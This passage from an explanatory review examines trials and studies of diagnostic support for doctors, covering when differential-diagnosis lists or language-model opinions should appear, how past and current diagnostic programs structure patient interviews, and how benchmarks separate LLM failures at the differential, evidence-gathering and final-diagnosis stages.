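In 2017, the group published a more realistic test. They built a tool into the record system that GPs already used. When the GP typed in the reason for encounter, the tool listed diagnoses, with common diseases first. The GP could click on a diagnosis to see its symptoms and record whether the patient had them, and the tool reordered the list as information came in.

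Thirty-four GPs from in and around London each saw six actors in ten-minute appointments without the tool and then, on average 11 days later, six others with it. Their working diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58% with it, an odds ratio of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.77). Consultations with the tool weren't significantly longer, and the GPs didn't order significantly more tests. The actors were equally satisfied with and without it.

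Because the tool always came second, practice might explain part of the improvement. The researchers chose this order so that experience with the tool couldn't affect the GPs' baseline performance. They checked for learning by testing whether GPs did better on later patients within each session, and found no significant trend. This is reassuring, but with only 34 GPs they could have missed a modest one. GPs might also have improved by thinking about the first session or reading up on a case in the days between sessions, which wouldn't show up as a trend within a session.

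The improvement is also hard to attribute to the early list alone. With the tool, GPs recorded about 12 pieces of coded information per consultation, compared with fewer than two without it. Most normally wrote their notes after the patient had left. Writing down findings during the conversation, next to a list that kept changing, could improve a diagnosis even if the list had appeared later.

The timing also differed from the online trials. A GP has to hear about the abdominal pain before typing it in, and the actor playing the patient can keep talking while the GP types. The patient may therefore have said quite a lot before the tool shows its list. The results don't include how long the actors spoke before the list appeared.

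### Why might a list help?

One explanation is that a list makes doctors less sure of their first idea, so they ask more and change their minds more readily. Kourtidis and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with British GPs and found little support for it.

In the first, 194 GPs each read two cases, gave an initial diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the cases, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. After they read ambiguous new information, their certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

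The second experiment used a shorter list and let 248 GPs request up to seven further facts, all designed to be uninformative. GPs who had seen a list asked for slightly more of these facts, though again the difference wasn't significant. But they rated the facts as supporting their initial diagnosis significantly more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured when they found it. So in the third experiment, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and recruited new GPs. The table compares GPs whose initial diagnosis was the expected one.

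| | No list | List including the GP's diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| Average rise in certainty (0–10 scale) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Support seen in the uninformative facts (0–10 scale) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |

GPs changed their diagnosis about half as often when the list included it as when it didn't. This was the only statistically significant difference in the table between those two lists. Removing the GP's diagnosis only returned the figures to where they were without any list, so the shorter list doesn't seem to have encouraged doubt. The last column comes from a separately recruited group, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised one.

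These results are compatible with the earlier trials because the GPs were given support at a different point. Kourtidis and colleagues asked GPs to commit to a diagnosis before showing them the list, whereas the early support group in England hadn't had to name one. Once people have written down an answer, they may use a list to check it, as the late support groups apparently did. The GPs in these experiments were also only moderately certain at first, so there was little overconfidence for a list to correct.

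A list may also change what doctors notice. The analysis of GPs' notes found that those who had used the tool with the actors also recorded observations relevant to other diagnoses. If GPs used some of their questions to check for different diseases, accuracy could improve without GPs asking more of them. This is plausible, but the tool encouraged GPs to record symptoms under several diagnoses, so fuller notes don't prove that they were thinking more broadly.

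### Should the doctor or the language model go first?

Language models have raised the question of timing again, because they can comment on a case at any point. Doctors who use them often prefer to think first. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with German GP trainees, participants typically described forming their own ideas and then checking them with a model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Patients seem to like this order too, judging by comments that people volunteered in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*.

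*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. Doctors in one group read the model's opinion before answering. Those in the other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then read the model's opinion and could revise their answers. In both groups, the model could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

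Two graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 75% with reference sources alone, 82% when they got a second opinion from the model and 85% when the model's opinion came first. The model alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of ten points or more.

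The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant. The result needs repeating because it covers only one part of the scale and comes from a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory. Second opinions raised the score for these items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

Doctors are harder to influence once they have given their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Chappidi, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were similarly reluctant to accept suggestions that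 contradicted their first assessment, even correct ones. Being led into an error by a wrong suggestion was less common, at about 7%.

Whether this independence is worth having depends on whether the doctor or the model is more often right when they disagree. Anything that makes the doctor agree with the model more often will improve the average result if the model is more often right, and do harm if the doctor is. The best order could therefore change as models improve, and differ between chest pain in a GP's surgery and a rare disease in a written hospital case.

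A doctor's opinion can also anchor the model's. In 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the model went first and 48% when the doctor did, although the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor who reads such a list may take it for confirmation when it partly reflects their own opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tested eight models from five developers, describes this influence as sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful.

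This second kind of anchoring is fairly easy to prevent. The system can generate the model's opinion from the case alone, store it, and show it only after the doctor has answered.

How help is presented may matter as much as when it comes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took the advice 64% of the time. These doctors changed their minds far more readily than the GPs who saw a late list, perhaps because a model gives arguments for one answer, while the list gave several diagnoses without recommending any. But when the model's advice came with a supporting citation, the share of physicians who resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

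Cusacovich and colleagues came closer to the conditions of general practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by language models. In 140 of these, another system listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses and suggested questions. The doctor's final three diagnoses included the correct one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with this help and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the help were about 11% longer. The company that makes the tool is one of the study's listed affiliations.

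When the tool's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them gave a matching wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see them still did so 40% of the time, because some cases are misleading for both people and models. The difference suggests that seeing the suggestions misled some doctors, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The tool appeared to help most with hard cases and to do slight harm in the easiest ones. This pattern is unreliable because the researchers measured difficulty by how well doctors without the tool had done in the same study. If those doctors were lucky with a particular case, it counted as easy and the tool looked worse by comparison, while bad luck had the opposite effect. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if the tool helped equally with every case.

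### Can a doctor have the list and still listen?

Early support conflicts with inductive foraging, at least in theory. Kostopoulou's group want GPs to have a dozen or more diseases in mind before they ask anything, while Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig want them to avoid bringing up specific diseases until the patient has finished talking.

The trials so far can't show whether an early list makes GPs interrupt sooner or miss an unexpected remark, because they gave doctors almost no chance to benefit from listening. The online cases presented patients as text, and GPs learned only what they asked for. Cusacovich and colleagues instructed their simulated patients to speak only when asked. Everett and colleagues gave doctors the whole case, including test results, before either the doctor or the model offered an opinion. The actors in the 2017 study could talk freely, but the researchers didn't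 report how much the actors volunteered.

An experiment to separate the two ideas would have to vary both when GPs start asking questions and whether they see a list of diagnoses. Some GPs would let the patient finish first, and others would start asking questions as soon as they knew the complaint. Half of each group would see the list as soon as they knew the complaint and half would never see it, making four groups. A fifth group would let the patient finish and only then see the list, which is the obvious compromise and might add less than a minute.

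The study would need three sets of cases. In the first, the right diagnosis would be on the list. In the second, it would be missing, and the decisive clue would be something the patient would mention if given time, like the tired woman's neck pain. In the third, the symptoms would have a common, harmless cause, as they do in most patients, so that researchers could count unnecessary tests and referrals. If Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig are right, showing the list at the start should do harm mainly in the second set, and showing it after the patient has finished should avoid most of that harm. If GPs can read a list and still listen properly, the timing should make little difference once the patient has had time to speak.

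Such a trial would need nearly 160 GPs in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting another rise from 63% to 69%. This assumes nine patients per GP, and that results cluster by GP as much as the English researchers expected.

Using actors also creates a problem that a larger sample can't fix. Researchers have to tell them what to leave out after an interruption, and that instruction would largely determine how harmful interrupting appears to be. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig doubt that studies with actors or written cases can capture the opening of a consultation, because so much of it depends on context. Researchers could instead record real patients, with the practice's computer randomly showing the list either at once or after a minute, and count how much patients volunteered in each case. They wouldn't need to wait for rare diseases, because every patient with a new complaint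 would provide data.

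## How have diagnostic programs divided the work?

Early support leaves the interview to the GP. A program that questions patients itself has to decide what to ask before it has any candidate diseases, and when to start asking about specific ones. Most programs since the 1960s have avoided the first decision, either by starting from a list of diseases or by leaving the start of the interview to a doctor.

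### Programs that start from a list

In 1968 Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett published a method they called sequential diagnosis. Their program had a fixed list of diseases, a probability for each, and a table of how often each finding occurs in each disease. At every step it compared the cost of each available test with the average saving from a more accurate diagnosis. It chose the most worthwhile test, updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and stopped when no remaining test was worth its cost.

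The program came close to the reasoner with a perfect memory, but only for a short list of diseases. It had no open phase, because every question was already a test between diseases on the list, and it assumed that the patient had exactly one of them. Gorry and Barnett tried it on congenital heart disease, where the patients have already reached a specialist and, unlike in general practice, the list is short enough for someone to fill in the table.

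Harry Pople, Jack Myers and Randolph Miller developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s in an attempt to cover all of internal medicine. A doctor entered the patient's findings, and the program looked up every disease they might suggest. A disease gained points for findings it explained, and lost points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that the patient didn't have. The program grouped the top-scoring disease with rivals that explained much the same findings, and asked questions to choose between them. Once it had settled on one, it set aside the findings that this disease explained and started again with the rest.

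INTERNIST-1's developers reported a kind of tunnel vision. The program worked on one group of competing diagnoses at a time, so if a patient had several diseases, it could ask many questions about a badly chosen group before considering anything else. This happened even though the program had profiles of some 500 diseases. Including hundreds of diseases in the first calculation therefore doesn't stop a program from narrowing its questions too early. Its successor, CADUCEUS, added links from findings to broad areas of disease as a partial remedy.

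### Programs that leave the opening to a doctor

Barnett's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital released DXplain in 1986. The doctor interviews and examines the patient, then types in the findings. DXplain ranks the diseases that could explain them, lists common diseases separately from rare ones, and suggests what to check next. In 103 consecutive internal medicine cases, its list included the correct diagnosis 73% of the time, at an average rank of about 11, so it is much more useful for reminding doctors of alternatives than for giving them the answer.

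DXplain also depends entirely on what the doctor learns in the open phase. If the young doctor in the French film had typed in only the location and severity of the headache, DXplain could not have taken the new diabetes medicine into account.

Single-disease prediction models start even later, after somebody has chosen a hypothesis. The Marburg Heart Score helps a GP who is considering coronary heart disease in a patient with chest pain, but it can't identify a thyroid problem as a possible cause of another patient's tiredness. Newer models apply machine learning to electronic health records, but they too mostly estimate how likely a patient is to have one particular disease.

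Hunik and colleagues reviewed such models for primary care in 2025 and found 15 studies, 11 of them about a single chronic condition. Only two studies had tested a model in primary care and none had a low risk of bias, so the reviewers concluded that the models weren't ready for use there.

A practice could in principle run hundreds of these models on every patient's record, in effect considering a very long list of hypotheses, but false alarms would be a problem. If 200 models each had a 1% false positive rate, a patient with none of the 200 diseases would still set off two alarms on average.

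### How current programs run the interview

Language models let patients describe a problem in their own words, which the older programs couldn't use. In *Think Like a Doctor*, the patient's first words can be as vague as "My belly feels weird", and the program starts generating hypotheses from them at once. It relies on a graph that links 338 diseases to their symptoms, causes and risk factors, which the researchers built from a Korean textbook for the practical part of the medical licensing exam. After each reply from the patient, the program goes through three steps:

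1. A trained model gives each of the 338 diseases a probability, and the program takes the top two as its hypotheses.
2. The program follows the graph from these two diseases to their symptoms, causes and risk factors, then to other diseases that share them, and then to the features of those other diseases. It drops any competing disease with a probability below 0.5%.
3. A language model reads this part of the graph as plain sentences, together with the conversation so far, and either asks another question or gives a diagnosis.

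Much of the program's breadth comes from the neighbours of its two hypotheses in the graph, which should reduce the risk of premature closure. At the end of the interviews, the right disease was one of the two hypotheses only 26% of the time, but it was in the extracted part of the graph 56% of the time. The program also recalculates everything after each answer, so a disease that has dropped out can come back.

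The program can't name a disease outside the 338, and about a quarter of the patients with a definite disease in the source records had one that wasn't among them. The researchers tried adding an "Other" label, which works like the reserve for "something else" that is so hard to calculate by hand. "Other" was among the program's top four answers for 90% of the patients whose disease was missing. But with this label, its first answer was right for only 12% of the diseases in the graph, down from 25%.

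The program in *DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts off the differential diagnosis for much longer. DiagLink greets the patient, invites them to describe the problem, and then works through two templates. One covers the main complaint and the present illness, and the other covers past illnesses, family history and personal history. The program looks for gaps in the template and asks one or two questions at a time, moving from general questions to specific ones. A language model draws up a differential diagnosis only after both templates are complete, and then asks questions to separate the candidates. The interview ends when three candidates remain or the program reaches its question limit.

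After the interview, DiagLink widens the list again. It matches the patient's symptoms to a large medical graph and takes the three diseases most closely connected to them. The language model scores these alongside its own candidates, and DiagLink shows the best three to the doctor but not to the patient. The doctor can reject these diagnoses, add others, or ask the patient more questions.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) chooses each question by calculation. The program starts with five candidate diagnoses and writes five possible questions. Four of these set the leading diagnosis against one of its rivals, and the fifth checks for a disease that isn't on the list. For each question, a language model predicts how the list would change after a "yes" and after a "no". Information gain makes up half of a question's score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers lead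 to very different kinds of disease, and the remaining 15% rewards keeping a spread of diagnoses open. The program asks the question with the highest score, updates its probabilities and repeats. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis reaches a probability of 97% or a lead of 85 percentage points.

In one example, a patient has abdominal pain, and appendicitis leads the list at 31%, just ahead of an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) at 27%. The program asks about a positive pregnancy test, one-sided pelvic pain and a missed period. After a "yes", three of the five diagnoses on the list are new, so the list does reopen. (A "no" would have been harder to interpret, because the question covers three things at once.)

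MedClarify's version of information gain treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely for every question, which causes problems when disease is rare. Suppose a single question could change the probability of disease as much as in Donner-Banzhoff's chest pain example, raising it from 2.5% to 42% or lowering it to 0.26%. The question's true expected gain would be about 0.09 bits, because few patients would give the answer that raises the probability. With equal weights, the formula gives minus 0.34 bits. A program that relied on this formula alone would rate one of the most important questions in the consultation as worse than asking nothing.

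The other parts of the score may make up for this. The language model also never gives a listed disease an initial confidence below 0.1, so the program seldom starts from a figure as low as 2.5%. But this minimum makes a rare disease look fairly likely as soon as it is listed.

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, rather than a language model, to calculate probabilities. The network is a diagram of causes and effects with a strength for each link. Its links run from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. A large language model builds the network in advance. It collects symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patient notes, takes the links from one medical reference page per disease, and estimates the strengths itself.

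During the interview, a smaller language model marks which symptoms and risk factors each reply confirms or denies. The network then recalculates the probability of every disease:

P(disease | evidence) ∝ P(disease | risk factors) × Π P(symptom present | disease) × Π P(symptom absent | disease).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the two Π signs mean multiplying over the symptoms the patient has confirmed and over those the patient has denied. The language model takes the result as input and either generates another question or stops. In one example, a patient has been coughing for three weeks and has started coughing up blood. The network gives tuberculosis a probability of 89%, and the program's next question is about chills or fever. Without the network, a small language model's next question is about headaches.

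All the diseases in the network are on the list from the start, and none can fall to a probability of exactly zero, but some can get very close. If the reference page for a disease doesn't mention a symptom, the network sets the symptom's probability at 1 in 1,000 for patients with that disease. Suppose half of the patients with a rival disease have the symptom. A single "yes" to that symptom then cuts the odds of the first disease against its rival by a factor of about 500, so a gap in one web page can do nearly as much damage as leaving the disease off the list. The formula also treats each disease as the whole explanation, so it can't represent a patient with two diseases, which INTERNIST-1 was meant to handle.

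In *Empowering Medical Multi-Agents with Clinical Consultation Flow for Dynamic Diagnosis*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added phases to prevent premature closure, because they had noticed that language models playing the doctor tended to finish after four or five turns. In their program, the inquiry phase gathers symptoms and ends in an initial diagnosis, the examination phase orders tests to confirm or challenge it, and the diagnosis phase weighs the results. At each turn, a language model chooses a phase and then an action from that phase's checklist, which another language model compiled from a medical textbook. The model choosing the phase can move forward or return to an earlier phase, which Wang and colleagues call a retrospective action.

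Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, explicitly follow the two-phase model of how doctors work. They argue that the opening phase depends on experience that doctors don't write down, so they trained two small networks on hospital records to supply it. One network chooses ten questions about the present illness from a set of 1,398. The other turns the answers into probabilities for several hundred diseases. The ten most likely diseases go to a large language model, which asks ten more questions to decide between them.

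The table sets the six designs side by side. "First answers" means the share of cases in which the program's top diagnosis was correct.

| Design | Before the first hypothesis | What starts the testing | Can the list reopen? | What its own comparison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Like a Doctor* | The patient's opening words | Nothing separate, since the first question is already a test | Yes, after every answer, within 338 diseases | Adding the hypothesis step raised correct first answers from 22% to 24% |
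| DiagLink, by Zhou and colleagues | Two history templates | Both templates are complete | Yes, through the answers, the graph search or the doctor | No test of the order of phases |
| MedClarify, by Wong and colleagues | In the hardest test, only age, sex and main complaint | Nothing separate | Yes, and new diseases can join at any turn | Calculated questions raised correct first answers from 38% to 43%, on average |
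| ProbMedTOD, by Saley and colleagues | The main complaint | Nothing separate | Yes, within a fixed set of diseases | Letting the network guide the questions added 1 to 5 points to correct first answers |
| The three-phase program of Wang and colleagues | Questions from an inquiry checklist | The language model chooses to move on | Yes, by going back a phase | The score for diagnostic reasoning rose from 36 to 42 with the inquiry phase alone, and to 56 with all three |
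| The two-phase program of Sun and colleagues | Ten questions from a trained network | The tenth question | The design includes no return to the opening | The trained opening raised correct first answers from 34% to 49% on Chinese records and from 23% to 31% on American ones |

### Which of them have an open phase?

In half of these designs, the open phase ends once the patient has stated the complaint. *Think Like a Doctor*, MedClarify and ProbMedTOD are broad only in that many diseases remain possible diagnoses. Even MedClarify's "exploratory" question is narrow. In the abdominal pain example, it asks whether the pain follows fatty meals and is in the upper right of the abdomen, and whether there is an examination finding that points to the gallbladder. Wong and colleagues call it exploratory because no gallbladder disease is on the list yet, but it is a closed question about one disease.

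DiagLink has a long stretch in which no disease directs the questions. Once the patient has described the problem, gaps in the template determine what comes next, which is much closer to the "reserve judgment" approach of the textbooks of 1970 than to inductive foraging. One advantage of a template over both a short list and a hurried GP is that it includes questions about past illnesses and medicines even when nothing has suggested that they matter.

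One of the 12 cases in Zhou and colleagues' user study illustrates this. Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that the patient took every night to prevent urinary infections, had scarred her lungs. DiagLink recorded that she took a nightly antibiotic, although she couldn't remember its name. But it listed three other causes of lung scarring, and the doctor gave the same three. The opening had turned up the clue, but the program and the doctor both failed to form the right hypothesis from it. (DiagLink did recommend finding out which antibiotic it was.)

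Of these programs, Sun and colleagues' has the opening most like what GPs did in the Marburg recordings, though it resembles the middle of those consultations rather than the start. The program may ask for details of a symptom, such as whether chest pain spreads, only after the patient has confirmed the symptom itself, which is very like asking a descriptive question. Its training rewarded it partly for uncovering any new finding, whatever disease the finding pointed to, and partly for answers that changed the predicted diagnoses. So it learned to search for findings while taking the differential into account, as GPs probably do. But 1,264 of its 1,398 questions are yes-or-no questions, and the program chooses every question it asks.

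Wang and colleagues' inquiry phase also works from a checklist. In their example of an action, the program selects "chief complaint" and then asks whether the patient has a headache. This is the early switch to closed questions that Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig warn against.

None of the six programs lets the patient lead beyond the opening statement. They could easily do so, since a program can ask "Have you noticed anything else?" repeatedly without keeping other patients waiting.

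### What do the phases add?

No study here compares a program that has phases with an otherwise identical program without them, so the gains in the table are only indirect evidence.

*Think Like a Doctor* compared its program with and without a hypothesis step, which comes fairly close to testing whether a program should form hypotheses early. Without the step, the program looked up the symptoms that best matched the patient's own words and used the part of the graph around them. With it, the program started from the two most likely diseases. The improvement was about seven patients out of 275, which could be chance. The graph helped more, raising correct first answers from 14% to 22%, though it doubled the interview from 7.5 turns to 15.3.

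The same study tested a program, adapted from an earlier one, that stopped too soon. It retrieves candidate diseases by similarity to the patient's symptoms and stops when its confidence passes a threshold. It finished after two turns on average, and its first answer was right in only 11% of cases. A language model trained on example interviews, which decided when it had enough evidence to stop, took about seven turns and was right in 25%.

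Most of MedClarify's benefit came from asking questions at all, rather than from its method of choosing them. When Wong and colleagues hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the language model's immediate guess was right in 17% of cases on average. Asking ten questions without any special method for choosing them raised this to 38%, and choosing questions by calculation raised it to 43%, close to the 46% the model achieved with the complete case.

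Calculated questions help less reliably in a short interview. When Wong and colleagues allowed only five questions, calculated questions did better in five comparisons and worse in four, across three language models and three sets of cases. These results don't support their description of the findings as consistent. With GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three models on two of the sets, calculated questions lowered accuracy on one set from 46.5% to 38%. A method that helps only after more than five questions would be awkward in an eight-minute consultation, but less so for a program that interviews patients before they see the doctor.

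In two of the studies, much of the improvement came from interpreting the answers better rather than from asking better questions. Saley and colleagues first let the network guide only the questions, then also let the language model see the network's probabilities when it made the final diagnosis. For the two small models they tested both ways, guiding the questions added one to five percentage points to the rate of correct first answers, and using the probabilities at the end added another five to ten. Sun and colleagues gave the conversations from their trained program to an ordinary language model and asked it for a diagnosis. The model did slightly better than with its own conversations. They estimate that better questions accounted for about a quarter of their program's gain, and that the rest came from the network that turned answers into diagnoses.

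These results make sense if the hard part of the opening is knowing which diseases an incomplete story suggests, as the older studies of doctors also found. They are weaker evidence about questioning in general, because both programs chose mostly narrow questions. A patient who could speak freely might have given the ordinary language model much more information.

Saley and colleagues also found that their network stopped helping as the language models grew. On one set of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model they tested, gave the right first answer 70% of the time without the network and 67% with it. They think the larger models already do much of this reasoning implicitly. A better network might still have helped, because the automatically built one had serious gaps. When they replaced its links with links learned from a million simulated patients, the smallest model in that test gave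 the right first answer 59% of the time, up from 47%. They tried this only with small models, so the gain for a large model is unknown.

In Wang and colleagues' study, each phase improved the scores by itself, and all three together improved them most. The inquiry phase improved the choice of medical tests more than the others did, as one would expect if a good history helps the doctor know what to look for. These results seem to be the best evidence for phases, but a program with one long checklist and no phases might have done as well, since each phase came with its own textbook checklist and the complete program typically ran for eight turns instead of four or five. The scores also came from another language model, which compared each report with the full medical record.

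DiagLink's user study instead varied when doctors saw the program's diagnoses. Doctors who saw them at once were right first time in nine of twelve cases, and doctors who saw them only after committing to their own view were right in ten. There were too few cases to show which order is better. In both versions, the program completed its templates before it generated any hypotheses.

The simulated patients in these studies would also have hidden most of the benefit of an open phase. Wong and colleagues told theirs to reveal only one piece of information per question, so an open question like "Tell me more" could never yield more than a closed one like "Does it hurt when you swallow?" In Saley and colleagues' main experiments, the patient said no to anything that the medical notes didn't mention. The network then counted that "no" as evidence against every disease that causes the symptom, even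 if the real patient had the symptom but was never asked about it.

The choice of cases also leaves out a large part of general practice. *Think Like a Doctor* started with 50,289 emergency department visits and kept only the 20,672 that ended with the name of a disease. It discarded the rest because labels such as "abdominal pain" describe a finding. Sun and colleagues likewise excluded patients whose main diagnosis was a symptom. A program trained only on the remaining patients is given no cases like the third of adults in the Danish survey who left their GP with "symptoms only", so it has no examples from which to learn when to stop looking for a disease.

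## At which phase do present AI systems fail?

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between three ways a program can miss a diagnosis. The program may not include the disease among the possibilities when given only the complaint. It may include the disease but not obtain the finding that would confirm it. Or it may have all the necessary findings and still give the wrong diagnosis.

Most evaluations of medical language models have measured only whether a model can draw the right conclusion from a full record. Somebody has already talked to the patient and decided which details to write down. The choice of tests can also hint at the diagnosis. A record with a blood copper level in it suggests that a doctor suspected Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned published case reports into charts that a program could query.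 They added expected results for tests the doctors had not ordered, because a chart containing only the ordered tests would have pointed towards the answer.

The MedClarify study found that language models do far worse when given little more than the main complaint. A score on complete cases is therefore a poor guide to how a program would do at the start of a consultation.

### How big is the gap between the first list and the final answer?

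Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) scored the stages separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. The group, based mainly at the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, tested 21 general-purpose models released between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The oldest included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and the newest included GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

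Each model worked through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, three times. Each case was presented in stages, interspersed with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

The models' failure rates on the differential diagnosis questions often exceeded 80%, but according to Mass General Brigham, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their lists of possible diagnoses.

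The scoring rule explains much of this gap. The questions required every answer that applied, and any response that wasn't completely right counted as a failure. Suppose a question has eight possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it fails 83% of such questions. The rule affects final diagnoses much less, because a model that recognises the right disease can usually reject all the others at once.

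Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy measure that seems to give credit for partly correct lists. On that measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, whereas the failure rates differed by more than 70 points. So the models were worse at the earlier stage, but by much less than the failure rates suggest.

The failure rate also can't show that models settle too early. A model fails if it omits a disease on the manual's list, but also if it adds one that the manual rejects. The lists that helped British GPs in the early support trials averaged 17 diagnoses and would probably all have failed this test. To find out whether the models were too narrow, researchers would have to count omissions and additions separately.

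The paper's overall score, PrIME-LLM, aims to reward models that do well at every stage. It plots accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon and takes the area as a share of the largest possible pentagon. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the pentagon, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

A model with 80% accuracy on everything would have a PrIME-LLM score of 0.64, so the score is roughly accuracy squared. Squaring accounts for most of the wider spread that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of their measure. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and squaring those figures gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the actual score range of 0.64 to 0.78. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically.

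Marc Succi, the study's senior author, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis* that he believes the weakness is inherent in how language models work. He argued that they predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so, but aren't good at getting it. The study can't support the claim that they are bad at getting information, because the cases supplied the history and the models never had to question a patient.

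There are other reasons to doubt that the limit is permanent. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so some of the newest models weren't using their full capabilities. Even so, models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the others. No doctors answered the same questions, so we don't know how often a GP would reproduce the manual's list exactly.

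### Do the models look for the right evidence?

A September 2026 study by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing how well models gather evidence. It uses 71 neurological cases, each with a short video of a real patient and a chart based on the published report. The model first describes what it sees, such as a tremor or a drooping eyelid, and lists possible causes. In the consultation that follows, it starts with the video, asks all its history questions in one turn, orders all its tests in another, and gives a diagnosis.

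The models did badly at the first step. At most 15.5% to 32.4% of their descriptions named the sign correctly, depending on the model and the number of video frames. The true cause was missing from at least 84% of their initial lists of possible causes. Even when a model described the sign correctly, its list included the true cause only 19% of the time.

This task is very hard, though. A neurologist who saw only the clips recognised 10% of the signs and listed the right cause in 3% of cases, but made fewer suggestions per patient than the models did. A short clip without a history may not contain enough information for a good differential.

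The next table compares full consultations with and without the video. For the last column, the researchers kept the video and the history but replaced the tests the model had ordered with the tests that had established the diagnosis, along with their results.

| | Correct without video | Correct with video | Share of decisive tests obtained with video | Correct when given the decisive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
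| GPT-5.6-luna | 23.9% | 46.5% | 28.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 33.8% | 20.3% | 73.2% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 8.5% | 22.5% | 16.3% | 78.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 19.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 2.8% | 22.5% | 16.3% | 81.7% |
| Neurologist | not tested | 35.2% | 18.5% | not tested |

Li and colleagues conclude that getting the evidence is the bottleneck, and the last column strongly supports this. All five models could usually interpret the decisive results, but they seldom ordered the tests that would have produced them. However, some of the improvement may come from a hint, because giving a model only the decisive results also reveals which of the many possible tests mattered, much as an ordinary case report does.

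The neurologist also obtained few of the decisive tests, but was right more often than four of the five models and used fewer questions and tests than any of them. We can conclude little about neurologists in general from one person, but the result does suggest that failing to repeat the original doctors' investigations isn't unique to AI.

Evidence-gathering and the differential are hard to separate here, because a doctor or program will rarely order a test for a disease missing from the differential. When Li and colleagues gave the models lists of possible causes from the medical literature, the share of lists containing the right cause rose from under 10% to over 60%. Two of the five models then made significantly more correct diagnoses.

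Much of this benefit seems to have come from having a longer list, whatever was on it. Three models did worse when they received their own initial list at the start of the consultation. Adding an equal number of causes retrieved for a different kind of patient raised their accuracy again. This resembles how the British GPs became surer of a diagnosis after seeing it on a list, but nobody has shown that the explanation is the same.

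The study provides very little evidence about history-taking, which matters most in general practice. Many of the models' questions had no answer in the charts. Replacing a model's history with the one it had obtained without seeing the video lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while replacing the test results in the same way lowered it by 12.1 points.

### Interviews with simulated psychiatric patients

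In psychiatry, the interview supplies most of the evidence. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) had five models interview 345 simulated patients, each with one of 23 psychiatric disorders. A program playing the patient began with one symptom and revealed more only when the model asked about it specifically. After every answer, the model had to list the disorders it was still considering.

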